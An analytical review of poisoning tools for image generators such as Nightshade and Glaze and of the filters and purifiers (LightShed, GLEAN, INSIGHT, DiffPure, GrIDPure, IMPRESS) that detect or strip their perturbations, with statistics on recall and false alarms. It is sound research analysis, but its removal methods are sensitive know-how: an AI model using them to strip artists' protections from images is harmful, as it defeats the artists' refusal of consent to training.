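The deep nearest-neighbour filter is a simple countermeasure to Shafahi and colleagues' older feature-collision attack on classifiers. It runs every training picture through the network, takes the features from one of the last layers, and finds the k training pictures with the closest features. If most of these neighbours have a different label, the filter discards the picture. In the attack, a poisoned picture of a dog has nearly the same features as a picture of a fish, so most of its neighbours are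 fish and the filter discards it. The poisoner can't easily avoid this, because the attack works only if the two pictures have similar features. In tests on CIFAR-10, the filter caught nearly all such poison.

The filter can fail when many poisoned pictures are close together in feature space, because their nearest neighbours are then also poisoned. If m of them are clustered, k has to be more than about 2m for clean neighbours to outnumber poisoned ones.

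It is also hard to apply to an image generator. Web pictures have captions instead of a fixed set of labels, and "my best friend Max" may describe a dog as accurately as "a dog running in snow". The encoder of a latent diffusion model also has to preserve enough of a picture to redraw it, including its colours and layout. Two pictures may be close together in the encoder's latent space because both show a dark shape on a white background, so even a clean picture's caption may not match those of its neighbours.

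### Filters tried on Nightshade

For the version of the Nightshade paper published in 2024, Shan and colleagues tested several filters, using 300 poisoned pictures per concept.

One filter discards pictures with a high training loss, the denoiser's error in predicting the added noise. A clean model should make a large error when given the caption "dog" and a latent resembling a cat's. At a false alarm rate of 10%, this filter reached 47% recall, compared with 10% by chance, and 73% precision. But many clean web pictures also have a high loss because they are unusual or badly captioned. Discarding the unusual ones removes examples that help a model learn unusual cases.

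A related filter discards training examples whose gradients lie far from the rest. An example's gradient is the change to the model's weights that training on it would produce. The filter detected fewer than 32% of the poisoned pictures. The variety of clean pictures probably makes this filter less effective too. Nightshade's design may add to the problem, because its generated targets give the poisoned pictures similar gradients, and a group of similar gradients is harder to recognize as outliers.

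Another check uses an alignment model, which converts images and captions into vectors in a shared space and scores how well they match. This works against the crude attack that puts dog captions on cat pictures, but against Nightshade it achieved only 47% recall and 63% precision, again with 10% false alarms. Shan and colleagues attribute the failure to differences in how the alignment model and the generator's encoder are trained. The alignment model learns to match pictures with descriptions, so it responds mostly to the overall content, which is still a dog. The encoder learns to reproduce pictures, so it responds to fine detail, which the perturbation alters. The researchers concede that a trainer might build an alignment model that reacts to the perturbation as the generator does.

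Automatic re-captioning, which barely reduced the attack's success, fails for much the same reason. The captioning software recognizes the dog and writes "dog", which again wrongly pairs that word with cat-like features. Re-captioning would help if the software made the same mistake as the generator and wrote "cat", because the caption would then match the features. A poisoner can also attack the captioning model directly.

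A trainer can count how often each concept appears and look for sudden increases. Shan and colleagues trained a model from scratch on an average of 2,260 clean pictures per concept, so 300 poisoned ones would add about 13%. Random sampling alone would typically change such a count by about 48 pictures, or 2%. A trainer who knew the normal frequency could therefore notice the increase, but frequencies on the web shift with news and fashion. For a concept with a million clean pictures, 300 more would be within the normal sampling variation.

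Counting the pictures of each concept looks more promising for a small update. About 0.1% of the pictures in LAION-Aesthetic are associated with "dog", so a random update of 100,000 pictures would contain about 100 of them, and adding 300 poisoned ones would quadruple that number. The increase would point to the targeted concept but wouldn't show which pictures were poisoned. The trainer could leave out all the new dog pictures, which would do little harm if the model can already generate dogs.

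### How much poison a filter can miss

At 47% recall, a filter removes 141 of the 300 poisoned pictures and leaves 159, which is more than Nightshade needed in the attack tests. To leave fewer than 50, the filter needs a recall above

1 − 50/300 ≈ 83%.

Even this is a low bar for success, because 50 pictures still did serious damage.

Combining weak filters does not remove enough poisoned pictures. If the loss and alignment filters made their mistakes independently, together they would miss 0.53 × 0.53, or 28%, of the poisoned pictures, leaving 84, and would discard 19% of the clean ones. Adding a gradient filter with 32% recall would reduce the 84 to 57. The filters probably miss many of the same pictures, so the actual result would be worse.

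The poisoner can also make up for a filter by publishing more pictures. If 50 poisoned pictures have to get through, the poisoner needs to publish about 94 when the filter's recall is 47% and about 300 when it is 83%. At 99.98% recall, the poisoner needs 250,000, which is more than most artists could publish.

### LightShed's test for a reconstructed perturbation

In *LightShed*, Foerster, Behrouzi and colleagues (2025) reached 99.98% recall on Nightshade and report no false alarms on clean pictures. They trained a network on poisoned examples, which anyone can produce with the public tools, to estimate the perturbation in a single picture. For a clean picture, the estimate should be almost blank.

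To turn the estimate into a verdict, LightShed computes its Shannon entropy, a measure of how varied its values are:

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ,

where pᵢ is the share of the estimate that has the value i. A completely blank estimate has only one value, and its entropy is 0. Martin and colleagues, who ran the finished detector in their own experiments, give the default threshold as about 0.07 and report that it flags any picture above that. This is a sensitive test. If the entropy is in bits and the estimate is blank except for scattered points that share one other value, these points need to cover only about 0.84% of it to reach the threshold.

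Martin and colleagues also call the perturbations themselves "low-entropy", which is consistent with a test that flags high entropy because the two descriptions use different comparisons. A perturbation is more regular than the image that contains it, so a network can learn to pick it out, but the network's estimate of it is still more varied than a blank image.

A report of no false alarms is stronger evidence when more clean pictures were tested. If a detector's actual false alarm rate is f, the chance of seeing none in n independent tests is (1 − f)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives an upper limit on f of roughly 3/n with 95% confidence. No false alarms in 300 pictures would put the limit at about 1%, and none in 10,000 would put it at about 0.03%.

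If the 99.98% recall is a simple share of the pictures, the test must have included at least 4,000 poisoned ones, because one miss among fewer would round to 99.97% or less. With the same number of clean pictures, the upper limit on the false alarm rate would be 0.075%. Foerster and colleagues may have used more or fewer clean pictures, and the limit applies only to pictures like those they tested.

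Tramèr's theorem does not count against this result, because LightShed only has to recognize the alterations that a few existing programs make.

### Why the tools leave a detectable pattern

Martin and colleagues tried to find out what LightShed detects. They took nine pictures in different styles and made four versions of each: clean, treated with Glaze, treated with Nightshade, and treated with Nightshade followed by Glaze. They then examined LightShed's internal activations as it processed the 36 files.

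The pictures grouped mainly by subject, so a poisoned picture stayed close to its original. But within each group, the clean and Nightshade versions formed separate clusters, and the Glaze version overlapped with the version treated by both tools. The second and third layers of the network responded most strongly, as did a small set of channels (the separate feature maps within a layer) that responded across different pictures and styles. The deeper layers responded much less. This suggests that LightShed relies on medium-scale texture, and that the tools leave similar texture in unrelated pictures.

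Their other evidence is weaker. To test whether the perturbations follow the shapes in a picture, they blacked out one square of the clean picture at a time and measured the average difference between the result and the poisoned picture. Inside the black square, that difference is the brightness of the poisoned picture, which is usually much larger than the perturbation. The resulting maps therefore mostly show where the picture is bright, and would look similar for almost any small perturbation. For a plain cube, the Glaze and Nightshade maps were nearly identical and followed the lighting. The frequency measurements are also hard to interpret, because some plots for this cube show both tools weakening the broadest patterns and others show both strengthening them.

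The study's detection rates need care too. Martin and colleagues present them as rates for pictures treated with each tool, but a later version of the study, by Martin, Chan and Ma, in *A Mechanistic Analysis of Training-Time Image Protection in Diffusion Models*, places them in an experiment on a single fixed picture. The experiment combined six kinds of noise with six masks, which vary the strength across the picture, and eight levels of overall strength. That makes 288 combinations, or 48 for each kind of noise, and the published percentages correspond to these counts:

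| Noise added to the picture | Average entropy of LightShed's estimate | Flagged, out of 48 |
|---|---|---|
| Random static | 2.418 | 37 |
| Static enlarged 2 times | 0.164 | 20 |
| Static enlarged 4 times | 0.002 | 0 |
| Glaze | 0.908 | 24 |
| Nightshade | 1.271 | 45 |
| Nightshade, then Glaze | 2.460 | 48 |

The 94% for Nightshade (45 of 48) does not contradict Foerster and colleagues' 99.98%, because it comes from masked and often weakened versions of Nightshade's noise on one picture. The 50% for Glaze is doubtful because elsewhere the paper describes LightShed as detecting Glaze-derived noise in nearly all cases, with an entropy of about 2.4.

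Applying both Nightshade and Glaze made detection easier. The average entropy of the estimate was nearly twice as high as for Nightshade alone, and LightShed flagged every combination. Martin and colleagues say that the tool applied last determines how the result affects detection, but this cannot be the full explanation, because Glaze was applied last and was much harder to detect by itself. A simpler explanation is that the two perturbations together make a larger change, and LightShed has learned to recognize both. The finding is awkward for artists, because the University of Chicago advises them not to post pictures treated with Nightshade alone, which encourages them to use both.

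### Unfamiliar tools and ordinary web pictures

Foerster and colleagues report that a single LightShed model can recognize the perturbations of several tools, which helps a trainer who doesn't know which one an artist used. Recognizing a tool that did not exist when the model was trained is harder, and on their LightShed web page, the researchers describe detection as identifying "known poisoning techniques".

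LightShed never flagged static enlarged four times, which Martin and colleagues attribute to its training on Glaze and Nightshade. But it flagged ordinary static in 37 of 48 cases, even though that training, as they describe it, didn't include ordinary static either. The detector seems to react to some fine-grained irregularities whether or not a poisoning tool made them.

In the later version of the study, Martin and colleagues added another unfamiliar pattern, with fine noise in the busy parts of a picture and coarse noise in the flat parts. They varied the noise's statistics from picture to picture. LightShed's detection rate fell between those for Glaze and Nightshade, so irregular noise was not enough to escape the detector. However, the researchers built this pattern as a probe, and it was not designed to steer a generator towards a wrong concept. A new poisoning tool would have to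 do that while staying faint, and whether it could be detected remains an open question.

The result for ordinary static also raises a concern about false alarms. Photographs taken in poor light contain sensor noise, scanned prints contain grain, and some illustrators add grain on purpose. Such images are common on the web, but a small test collection might contain few of them, and one picture with artificial static cannot show how often LightShed would flag them. Websites also resize and compress uploaded images, which can weaken a perturbation or add new patterns. Martin and colleagues say LightShed is still effective after moderate processing of this kind. Nobody has published its error rates on hundreds of millions of web pictures, and they would be difficult to measure because no one knows which of the pictures are poisoned.

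### Base rates

Even a low false alarm rate produces many false alarms when poison is rare. Suppose that 1 picture in 10,000 is poisoned, and that a detector has 99.98% recall and a false alarm rate of 1%. A million pictures contain 100 poisoned ones, and the detector catches practically all of them. It also flags 1% of the 999,900 clean pictures, which is 9,999. Only about 1% of the flagged pictures are then poisoned. In general, if a share π of the pictures is poisoned, and the detector has recall r and false alarm rate f,

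precision = πr / (πr + (1 − π)f).

With the same recall and the same share of poison, precision depends on the false alarm rate as follows.

| False alarm rate | Clean pictures flagged per million | Share of flagged pictures that are poisoned |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9,999 | 1% |
| 0.075% | 750 | 12% |
| 0.01% | 100 | 50% |
| 0.001% | 10 | 91% |

The Nightshade tests were run under conditions that favoured the filters. If the loss filter caught 141 poisoned pictures with 73% precision, it also flagged about 52 clean ones. With a false alarm rate of 10%, that implies only about 520 clean pictures, so more than a third of the collection was poisoned. If the filter caught the same 141 pictures among 100,000 clean ones, it would also raise 10,000 false alarms, and its precision would drop to 1.4%.

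Low precision may not matter to a company that only wants a safe model. At a false alarm rate of 1%, the company would discard about 6 million clean pictures from a collection of 600 million, and it may be able to spare them. The loss is more serious if the false alarms fall mainly on one kind of picture, such as grainy photographs or heavily textured paintings, because the model would then learn that kind badly.

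Poison also has to be concentrated to work. If a concept had 300 poisoned pictures and 2,260 clean ones, a detector with a 1% false alarm rate would flag all or nearly all of the 300 and about 23 clean pictures, for a precision of 93%. A trainer could therefore count the flagged pictures for each concept and closely inspect only the concepts with many. This works less well for a very common concept such as dogs, where 600,000 clean pictures would produce 6,000 false alarms and make 300 poisoned pictures hard to notice.

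### Detection as a do-not-train signal

Poisoners can reply, as Shan and colleagues do, that if detectors were reliable, the perturbation would serve as a do-not-train mark. The mark is part of the image itself, so it remains when someone copies the file to another site.

The argument for discarding poisoned pictures instead of repairing them is strongest for base-model training. A company with hundreds of millions of pictures loses little by leaving out the flagged ones, and this is simpler than repairing them and checking the result. But the poison then protects only the treated pictures. Undetected poison can also deter a company from collecting pictures without permission, because a few hundred poisoned ones may spoil a concept for the whole model. Once the company can filter them out, it has less to fear from taking everything else, including the same artist's older, untreated works.

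Detection more clearly harms the artist when someone is trying to copy that artist's style. Glaze can work even when an artist has treated only a quarter of the works, but a copyist with a reliable detector could set that quarter aside and train on the rest. Artists who began using Glaze after years of posting online would be especially exposed. The copyist would run short of training images only if the artist had treated nearly everything.

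A trainer does not have to discard the images a detector flags. LightShed detects poisoned images by estimating the perturbation, so a trainer who uses it already has an estimate to subtract from the flagged images.

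## Removal learned from paired images

A trainer who lacks the original of a poisoned picture can still run other, clean pictures through a public poisoning tool such as Nightshade and keep both versions. Subtracting the clean version from the poisoned one gives the exact perturbation. A network trained on many thousands of such pairs may learn to estimate the perturbation in a picture whose original the trainer doesn't have.

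Call the network g. It takes a poisoned picture y and outputs an estimate δ̂ = g(y), which the trainer subtracts to get x̂ = y − δ̂. Since y = x + δ,

x̂ − x = δ − δ̂,

so the recovered picture is wrong by exactly as much as the estimate is. A perfect estimate gives pixel recovery, and an estimate of zero leaves all the poison in place. A poor estimate can also do harm. If the network outputs a pattern as strong as the perturbation but unrelated to it, subtracting that pattern doubles the squared error.

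Pairs show how δ depends on x, which general knowledge of pictures does not. In the earlier example, a tool always adds a tenth of a picture's coefficient. A network trained on enough pairs will learn to divide the poisoned coefficient by 1.1, even if the trainer doesn't know how the tool works.

### How LightShed learns a perturbation

Foerster and colleagues built LightShed on this principle. *Off-The-Shelf Image-to-Image Models Are All You Need...* (Pleimling, Abdullah and colleagues, 2026), which compares LightShed with other removers, describes the procedure. The trainer runs the public tools on clean pictures to make the pairs, then trains an autoencoder on them to extract the perturbation. To clean a poisoned picture, LightShed subtracts the autoencoder's output from it.

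An ordinary autoencoder learns to reproduce its input, but this one has to output the perturbation and leave out the picture. According to Martin and colleagues, the encoder suppresses the picture's content and the decoder rebuilds the perturbation from what remains. In its simplest form, such training minimizes the average of

‖g(x + δ) − δ‖² + ‖g(x)‖²

over the pairs. The first term is the error in estimating a known perturbation. The second penalizes the network for finding a perturbation in a clean picture. Without it, the network would see only poisoned examples and might learn to output some typical Nightshade texture for every picture. Foerster and colleagues used a more elaborate loss for the same job.

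LightShed subtracts its estimate of the poison only from pictures that its entropy test flags. It leaves the rest unchanged, both clean pictures and any poisoned ones that the test misses.

Making the pairs takes time but is affordable for a company. At a minute and a half per picture, poisoning 100,000 pictures with Nightshade would take one graphics card about 104 days, or 100 cards about a day. That is 2,500 hours of processor time, about a sixtieth of what it took to train the first version of Stable Diffusion. The trainer only has to make the pairs once, and the finished network can then clean any number of pictures.

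One network can handle several tools if the texture in y shows which tool made it. The version that Pleimling and colleagues tested was trained on pairs made with Nightshade, Glaze, Mist and MetaCloak. *MetaCloak* (2023) describes a tool for photographs, mainly of faces, that is meant to stop people from personalizing a generator on someone's pictures.

LightShed's code is harder to get than the poisoning tools. According to the project's page, it is available by email request and for research only. But the general method is public, and a company with its own engineers could build something similar.

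### How complete the removal is

Foerster and colleagues report that LightShed effectively removes Nightshade's perturbations. The University of Cambridge went further in its announcement, writing that the last step restores a picture to its "original, unprotected form". Taken literally, this would require the estimated perturbation δ̂ to equal the true perturbation δ at every pixel. Training a generator on the cleaned pictures can show only functional recovery, meaning that the pictures no longer poison the generator.

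Removal researchers mostly judge cleaned pictures by what a generator produces after learning from them. Pleimling and colleagues asked people to judge pictures of cats generated this way, using six questions modelled on LightShed's. The questions covered noise, artifacts, detail, fit to the word "cat", fit to the prompt, and realism. The study used Mist, and LightShed did poorly even though its training pairs included Mist images. Training a network on a tool's images therefore does not guarantee that it can undo that tool's changes.

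LightShed is particularly weak against faint perturbations. In their experiment with noise on a single picture, Martin and colleagues also tested 36 combinations of noise and mask at each of eight strength levels. At the weakest level, the average entropy of LightShed's estimate was 0.048, below the threshold of about 0.07, and it flagged only 11 of the 36, so it would have left the other 25 untouched. At the fifth level, the average was 1.416 and it flagged 26. A weaker perturbation presumably also moves the features less, so these misses may matter less to the trainer, but the researchers did not test this by training a generator on the pictures.

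High entropy shows only that the estimate δ̂ is varied, not that it is correct. Measuring removal requires comparing δ̂ with the true δ or training a model on the cleaned images.

### GLEAN's measurements on Glaze

In *GLEAN*, an earlier and much smaller project, Kim and Woo (2024) took both kinds of measurement. They trained a network on 100,000 image pairs to remove Glaze's perturbations and kept another 20,000 pairs for checking progress. The clean images came from Stable Diffusion, and the Glaze versions and strengths varied.

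Glaze's changes are easiest to see in flat areas of colour, where they look like ripples. Kim and Woo expected such regular patterns to show up well in a picture's frequencies, so they chose a network with two parallel channels, one for small neighbourhoods of pixels and one for the frequencies of the whole picture. They based the design on an image-sharpening network with only about 37,000 adjustable weights, small enough for a consumer graphics card. They also trained a second network to distinguish the estimated perturbations from real ones, and used its feedback to make the first network's estimates more realistic.

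They then tested GLEAN on historical artworks by Gustave Doré, Rembrandt and Van Gogh. They measured the distance to the originals as PSNR (peak signal-to-noise ratio), a logarithmic scale on which a higher number means a smaller squared error. The table converts their figures to a typical error per pixel value, on the scale from 0 to 255. Its last three columns show how often 20 volunteers chose each of three generators when comparing their imitations, as a share of all choices. One generator was fine-tuned on the originals, one on the Glaze versions and one on the cleaned versions.

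| Artist | Error with Glaze | Error after GLEAN | Chose originals | Chose Glaze | Chose GLEAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doré | 6.7 | 4.7 | 44% | 20% | 36% |
| Rembrandt | 4.3 | 3.4 | 41% | 16% | 43% |
| Van Gogh | 5.9 | 5.1 | 51% | 9% | 40% |

GLEAN reduced the typical pixel error only modestly, by 30% for Doré, 21% for Rembrandt and 14% for Van Gogh. Yet volunteers chose the imitations of Van Gogh from cleaned pictures more than four times as often as those from Glaze pictures. GLEAN apparently removed the part of the perturbation that affected the generator most. Kim and Woo did not measure the distance between E(x̂) and E(x), which would have tested this directly.

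The test was small, with only 20 volunteers. If each judged five sets of pictures per artist, which fits the percentages, there were 100 choices per artist. In that case, the gap between Glaze and GLEAN for Van Gogh is far too large to be chance, but the gap of 11 percentage points between GLEAN and the originals could be. The 100 choices are also less informative than they would be if each came from a different person. And all three artists are famous, so Stable Diffusion was probably already trained on their work and depended less on the cleaned pictures than it would for an unknown illustrator.

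Kim and Woo found that GLEAN's estimates of the poison sometimes included wrinkles and patterns in the artist's paint, which the subtraction then removed from the picture. The imitations still succeeded in these cases, but someone copying a painter's brushwork needs most of it intact. GLEAN made very small changes to clean pictures. Kim and Woo were unsure whether these would spoil an imitation, and they suggested detecting Glaze first, as LightShed later did with its entropy test.

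The choice of training pictures may explain part of the error. Kim and Woo wanted to use paintings by people, but Glaze ran only on Windows and macOS and could not be controlled from a command line. They estimated that applying Glaze to images of real paintings, which were larger than their training pictures, would take four to seven months on one graphics card. So they trained on generated pictures, which can contain artifacts that human art lacks. The network still helped with Rembrandt, which shows that some of what it learned carried over to pictures unlike its training examples.

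### A photograph as the reference

INSIGHT, which Shengwei An and colleagues published in 2024, uses a photograph of the poisoned picture in place of the missing original. A camera should record roughly what people see, so the photograph should lose much of the perturbation's fine pattern, which people hardly notice. The photograph also picks up changes in lighting and sharpness, which make it a poor substitute for the original by itself, so INSIGHT uses it as a guide. An optimizer adjusts the poisoned picture over 500 steps so that the autoencoder and the denoiser of a latent diffusion model respond to it as they do to the photograph. Other terms in the loss limit how far the picture's appearance may change.

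This method needs neither paired images nor a copy of the poisoning tool, so in principle it could work against a secret tool. However, someone has to photograph every picture by hand, which is feasible for 20 paintings by one artist but not for a base model's training collection.

Pleimling and colleagues, who call INSIGHT a supervised method because it uses references, tested it on 19 Van Gogh paintings treated with Mist. They used DreamBooth to fine-tune Stable Diffusion 1.5 on the paintings, either with Mist or after INSIGHT, then generated 1,000 pictures and had a classifier choose among 40 styles. Van Gogh's style was among the classifier's first three guesses for 1.3% of the pictures when the generator had learned from the Mist versions, and for 48.2% when it had learned from the INSIGHT versions. Random guessing would give 7.5%, so Mist had driven the generator away from the style,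 and INSIGHT restored much of it.

However, the style was the classifier's first guess for only 0.7% of the pictures after INSIGHT. Pleimling and colleagues compared the result with untreated Mist pictures but not with a generator trained on the originals, so it is hard to judge how close 48.2% comes to full recovery. Their own remover, a general image generator called FLUX that was given neither pairs nor photographs, reached 74.6%.

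Both methods moved the pictures further from the originals. PSNR fell from 25.9 for the Mist versions to 17.9 with INSIGHT and 19.6 with FLUX. The typical pixel error in INSIGHT's pictures was about two and a half times that in the poisoned ones. GLEAN improved both the pixels and the imitations, whereas INSIGHT improved only the imitations.

### Do pairs beat a better general model?

FLUX's success raises the question of whether a trainer needs pairs at all. Pleimling and colleagues tried to answer it with UnGANable, a tool that protects pictures of faces from one kind of manipulation. In this manipulation, someone finds the internal code from which a face generator would reproduce a picture, then changes that code to alter the face. UnGANable adds a perturbation that leads the search to the wrong code, so the generator produces a different person. Nobody trains a model on these pictures,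 but the remover's task is much the same.

They made 5,000 pairs of generated faces, each with and without the perturbation, and fine-tuned a version of the image generator Stable Diffusion XL on them for 15,000 steps. They counted a removal as successful if face-recognition software matched the face that came out of the search to the original person. They tested only faces that UnGANable had fully protected, so the success rate without any removal was zero. The percentages they report are consistent with a test set of 234 faces.

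| Remover | Learned from pairs | Faces matched | Success rate | PSNR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple blur | No | 148 | 63.25% | 32.4 |
| Stable Diffusion XL with a text prompt | No | 149 | 63.68% | 30.7 |
| Stable Diffusion XL fine-tuned on pairs | Yes | 163 | 69.66% | 25.3 |
| Stable Diffusion XL without a prompt | No | 175 | 74.79% | 32.1 |
| Stable Diffusion 3 with a text prompt | No | 182 | 77.78% | 31.5 |

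Pleimling and colleagues compare the 69.66% with the 63.68% and conclude that training on pairs helped, but less than switching to the newer Stable Diffusion 3. They suggest that a larger and better general model can outperform one trained on pairs.

The numbers support this only weakly. The gain from pairs is 14 faces out of 234, which could be chance. The two Stable Diffusion XL models were also different versions, one made for refining pictures and the other for following editing instructions, so the pairs were not the only difference. Leaving out the text prompt raised the refining version's score to 74.79%, higher than the fine-tuned version's. Size cannot explain why Stable Diffusion 3 did better, because it has 2 billion adjustable weights and the refining version of Stable Diffusion XL has 6.6 billion.

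Stable Diffusion 3's lead also depends on how the prompt is worded. Pleimling and colleagues tried eight prompt settings, and the model's success rate ranged from 63.68% to 77.78% and averaged 68.59%. The published comparison uses the best of the eight. A trainer who picked a setting without testing it could expect to do about as well as with the model that learned from pairs. A trainer could test the settings on home-made pairs, using the pairs to choose the remover rather than to train it.

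The experiment is a poor test of LightShed. LightShed estimates the perturbation and subtracts it, so wherever the estimate is zero, the pixels stay unchanged. The fine-tuned Stable Diffusion XL redraws the whole picture. Its outputs have a PSNR of 25.3, compared with 32.4 for the protected pictures, so it changed the faces far more than UnGANable had. Training a subtracting network on the same 5,000 pairs would be a fairer test.

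### Secret, random and new tools

To learn removal from pairs, a trainer must be able to run the poisoning tool. Glaze and Nightshade have been downloaded almost nine million times, according to the University of Cambridge, so trainers can get them too. A poisoner could keep a tool private and might do damage even alone, since about a hundred pictures were enough to corrupt a concept in Nightshade's tests on updated models. But a private tool can't protect artists in general.

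A trainer without access to the poisoning tool has to use a public one and hope that the two produce similar perturbations. Foerster and colleagues report that LightShed generalizes across techniques, but the four tools it was trained on include most of the well-known ones. When Martin and colleagues gave LightShed static enlarged four times, its estimate of the perturbation was almost blank, so subtracting that estimate would have removed almost nothing. Kim and Woo had no evidence on whether GLEAN could remove perturbations other than Glaze's.

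A new tool could also shift a picture's colours instead of adding a pattern to it, and *MetaCloak* tests a variant that does this. Generators trained on the colour-shifted pictures produced oddly coloured images, while the usual version led to broken patterns and stripes. A network that has learned to find fine texture may well miss a smooth shift in colour. However, the variant was less effective when the user's prompt differed from the one assumed when the change was computed.

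If the new tool is public, the trainer can make new pairs and train again. Kim and Woo did this with version 2.1 of Glaze, which its makers had changed to resist an earlier attack. Glaze has since reached version 2.2, according to its *Protecting Artists from Generative AI* page.

Randomness can make the method fail even when the tool is public, but only under certain conditions. For example, the earlier tool adds or subtracts a tenth of a coefficient at random. If the poisoned coefficient is 21, the change was either about +1.9 or about −2.3. A network trained to minimize the squared error outputs the average of the possible changes, weighted by how likely they are, which here is about −0.2. Subtracting that average leaves the coefficient about as far from its original value as before, and training on more pairs will not help.

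This works for the poisoner only because the tool's change can't be inferred from the number 21. If a tool picked one of 20 ripple patterns at random and the pattern were recognizable in the picture, the network would need examples of all 20 and could then subtract the right one. The perturbations in GLEAN's training pairs varied in strength and version, and one small network still learned to reduce them. The poisoner's random choices therefore have to be hard to infer from y, while the perturbation still moves the features far enough to mislead a generator. A trainer facing such a tool gains little from pairs and has to rely on knowledge of what ordinary pictures look like.

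## Removal with a general model of images

Image generators learn from enormous collections what ordinary pictures look like, so a trainer can use one to redraw a poisoned picture. The trainer doesn't need pairs of clean and poisoned versions of the same pictures, a copy of the poisoning tool, or even the tool's name. But the generator fills in parts of the picture with guesses, and the result doesn't show which parts.

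### Adding noise and removing it

DiffPure, which Nie and colleagues built for classifiers, adds noise to an image and then removes it with a diffusion model. The noise hides fine detail first, because it is faint, and broad shapes last. If the trainer adds little noise, much of the perturbation survives and the diffusion model preserves it with the rest of the picture. If the trainer adds a lot, only the broad shapes survive and the model invents everything else. Nie and colleagues expected a small amount of noise to be enough in most cases, because the perturbations are small. A classifier also tolerates some invented detail, because slightly different fur on a dog doesn't change the correct label.

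Copying a style requires more accurate cleaning. In *Can Protective Perturbation Safeguard Personal Data from Being Exploited by Stable Diffusion?*, Zhao, Duan and colleagues (2023) found that DiffPure left some of the perturbation at low noise and changed the picture's structure at high noise. Their example is an abstract Picasso, where the points and lines are the whole content. DiffPure's diffusion models are also typically limited to 256 by 256 pixels, while Stable Diffusion often needs 512 by 512.

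Their own method, GrIDPure, applies a weak version of DiffPure many times. It cuts the picture into overlapping squares that fit the diffusion model, adds a little noise to each, removes it, and averages the squares where they overlap so that no seams appear. It then blends the result x̃ᵢ with the picture xᵢ that went in,

xᵢ₊₁ = (1 − γ) · x̃ᵢ + γ · xᵢ,

and repeats the process on xᵢ₊₁. A larger weight γ makes each round change the picture less.

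The Gaussian example with two frequency bands shows why many weak passes can preserve more of an image than one strong pass. If a band has variance v and the trainer adds noise of variance s, an ideal denoiser keeps a share v/(v + s) of the band's content. One pass with s = 36 keeps 10% of the fine detail (v = 4) and 92% of the broad patterns (v = 400). Ten passes with s = 1.04 also keep 10% of the fine detail, but they keep 97% of the broad patterns. Both approaches shrink the original's fine detail as much as they shrink the perturbation in that band, and the model fills in invented detail. Neither removes much of a perturbation in the broad patterns.

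Zhao and colleagues tested GrIDPure on portraits and paintings. For pictures poisoned with AdvDM, the tool that Liang, Wu and colleagues introduced in *Adversarial Example Does Good*, the typical pixel error after GrIDPure was about 7.5 levels out of 255. After DiffPure, it was about 18 with less noise and 20 with more. The comparison leaves out the untreated poisoned pictures, so it doesn't show whether GrIDPure brought them closer to the originals.

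GrIDPure's lead was smaller when Zhao and colleagues judged the images a generator produced after training on the purified pictures. They used the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares two sets of pictures using features from an image-recognition network and is lower when the sets are more alike. For portraits treated with AdvDM, the FID was 121 after GrIDPure and 118 after the stronger DiffPure. In a separate experiment, which may have used a different way of fine-tuning, the FID was 425 without purification, 130 after JPEG compression and 119 after simple blurring. GrIDPure did better on an automatic score of picture quality, scoring 0.85 to blurring's 0.76. For paintings treated with Glaze, the FID was 195 after GrIDPure and 201 or 203 after DiffPure.

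Zhao and colleagues consider GrIDPure better suited to photographs and modern-style art than to oil paintings, because it can remove the texture of the paint along with the perturbation.

A newer diffusion model also improves DiffPure. *Adversarial Perturbations Cannot Reliably Protect Artists From Generative AI* points out that the makers of Mist had tested their tool against DiffPure with an outdated, low-resolution model. DiffPure worked significantly better with Stable Diffusion XL.

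### Matching a picture to its own reconstruction

*IMPRESS* (Cao, Wang and colleagues, 2023) builds on the observation that the autoencoder in a latent diffusion model reproduces clean pictures more closely than poisoned ones. Poisoning gives a picture misleading features, which make its reconstruction differ from the input. In one example, the reconstruction of a Monet painting treated with Glaze looked closer to Cubism, the target style.

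IMPRESS searches for a picture x̂ that stays close to the published picture y and also survives reconstruction. It minimizes

‖x̂ − D(E(x̂))‖² + α · max(LPIPS(x̂, y) − Δ, 0),

where E and D are the encoder and decoder, Δ is the visible change that the trainer allows, and α is a weight. The left-hand term measures how far the picture is from its own reconstruction. The right-hand term has the same form as the penalty in Nightshade's formula, but here it keeps the purified picture close to the poisoned one. Cao and colleagues left the denoiser out of the reconstruction because including it would make the search much harder.

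Many pictures other than the original can satisfy this condition. An autoencoder reproduces smooth pictures easily but loses some fine texture from detailed ones, so the original may not match its reconstruction perfectly. The optimizer can then produce a picture that scores better than the original by smoothing texture away.

To test IMPRESS, Cao and colleagues wrote their own version of Glaze from the published description and treated 24 works by each artist. They fine-tuned an image generator on the works, then used a classifier based on CLIP, a model that scores how well pictures match texts, to rank 39 art styles for each generated picture. The correct style was in the top three for 90.8% of pictures when the generator had learned from the originals, 42.5% when it had learned from the Glaze-treated works, and 87.0% when IMPRESS had purified those works first. Random guessing would give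 about 8%, so this version of Glaze left much of the style recognizable even without purification. With a different classifier, the result was 82.3% after IMPRESS and about 68% after either JPEG compression or resizing.

Within two months, the Glaze team ran Cao and colleagues' code and raised several objections in *A Response to Glaze Purification via IMPRESS* (Shan, Wu and colleagues, 2023).

- *Famous artists.* Stable Diffusion already knew the styles of Monet and Van Gogh. When the team tried two living artists, Karla Ortiz and Kim Van Deun, the generator's pictures had many artifacts.
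- *Smooth styles.* IMPRESS also did poorly on Ivan Aivazovsky and Ivan Shishkin, two historical painters with smooth surfaces. The team suggests that the optimizer has to be very precise to restore a smooth surface.
- *The classifier.* A badly made Cubist picture is still Cubist, so a style classifier can count a poor imitation as a success.
- *Clean pictures.* IMPRESS blurred untreated artworks by removing their texture.

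The evidence is a set of example pictures, without ratings, from a team defending its own tool. Still, the objection to the classifier is convincing, and it also applies to many of the automatic results for other purifiers. Shan and colleagues had used a similar measure themselves and dropped it in October 2023.

In a later user study, a different purifier, Noisy Upscaling, worked about equally well for historical and contemporary artists, so the objection about famous artists doesn't apply to every purifier.

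### Why upscaling needs noise first

An upscaler turns a small picture into a larger and sharper one. The Stable Diffusion upscaler was trained on pictures with added Gaussian noise, so it removes that kind of noise and sharpens what is left. A perturbation is a structured pattern, which the upscaler preserves as if it were part of the picture. Pleimling and colleagues note that upscaling alone does not remove the perturbation.

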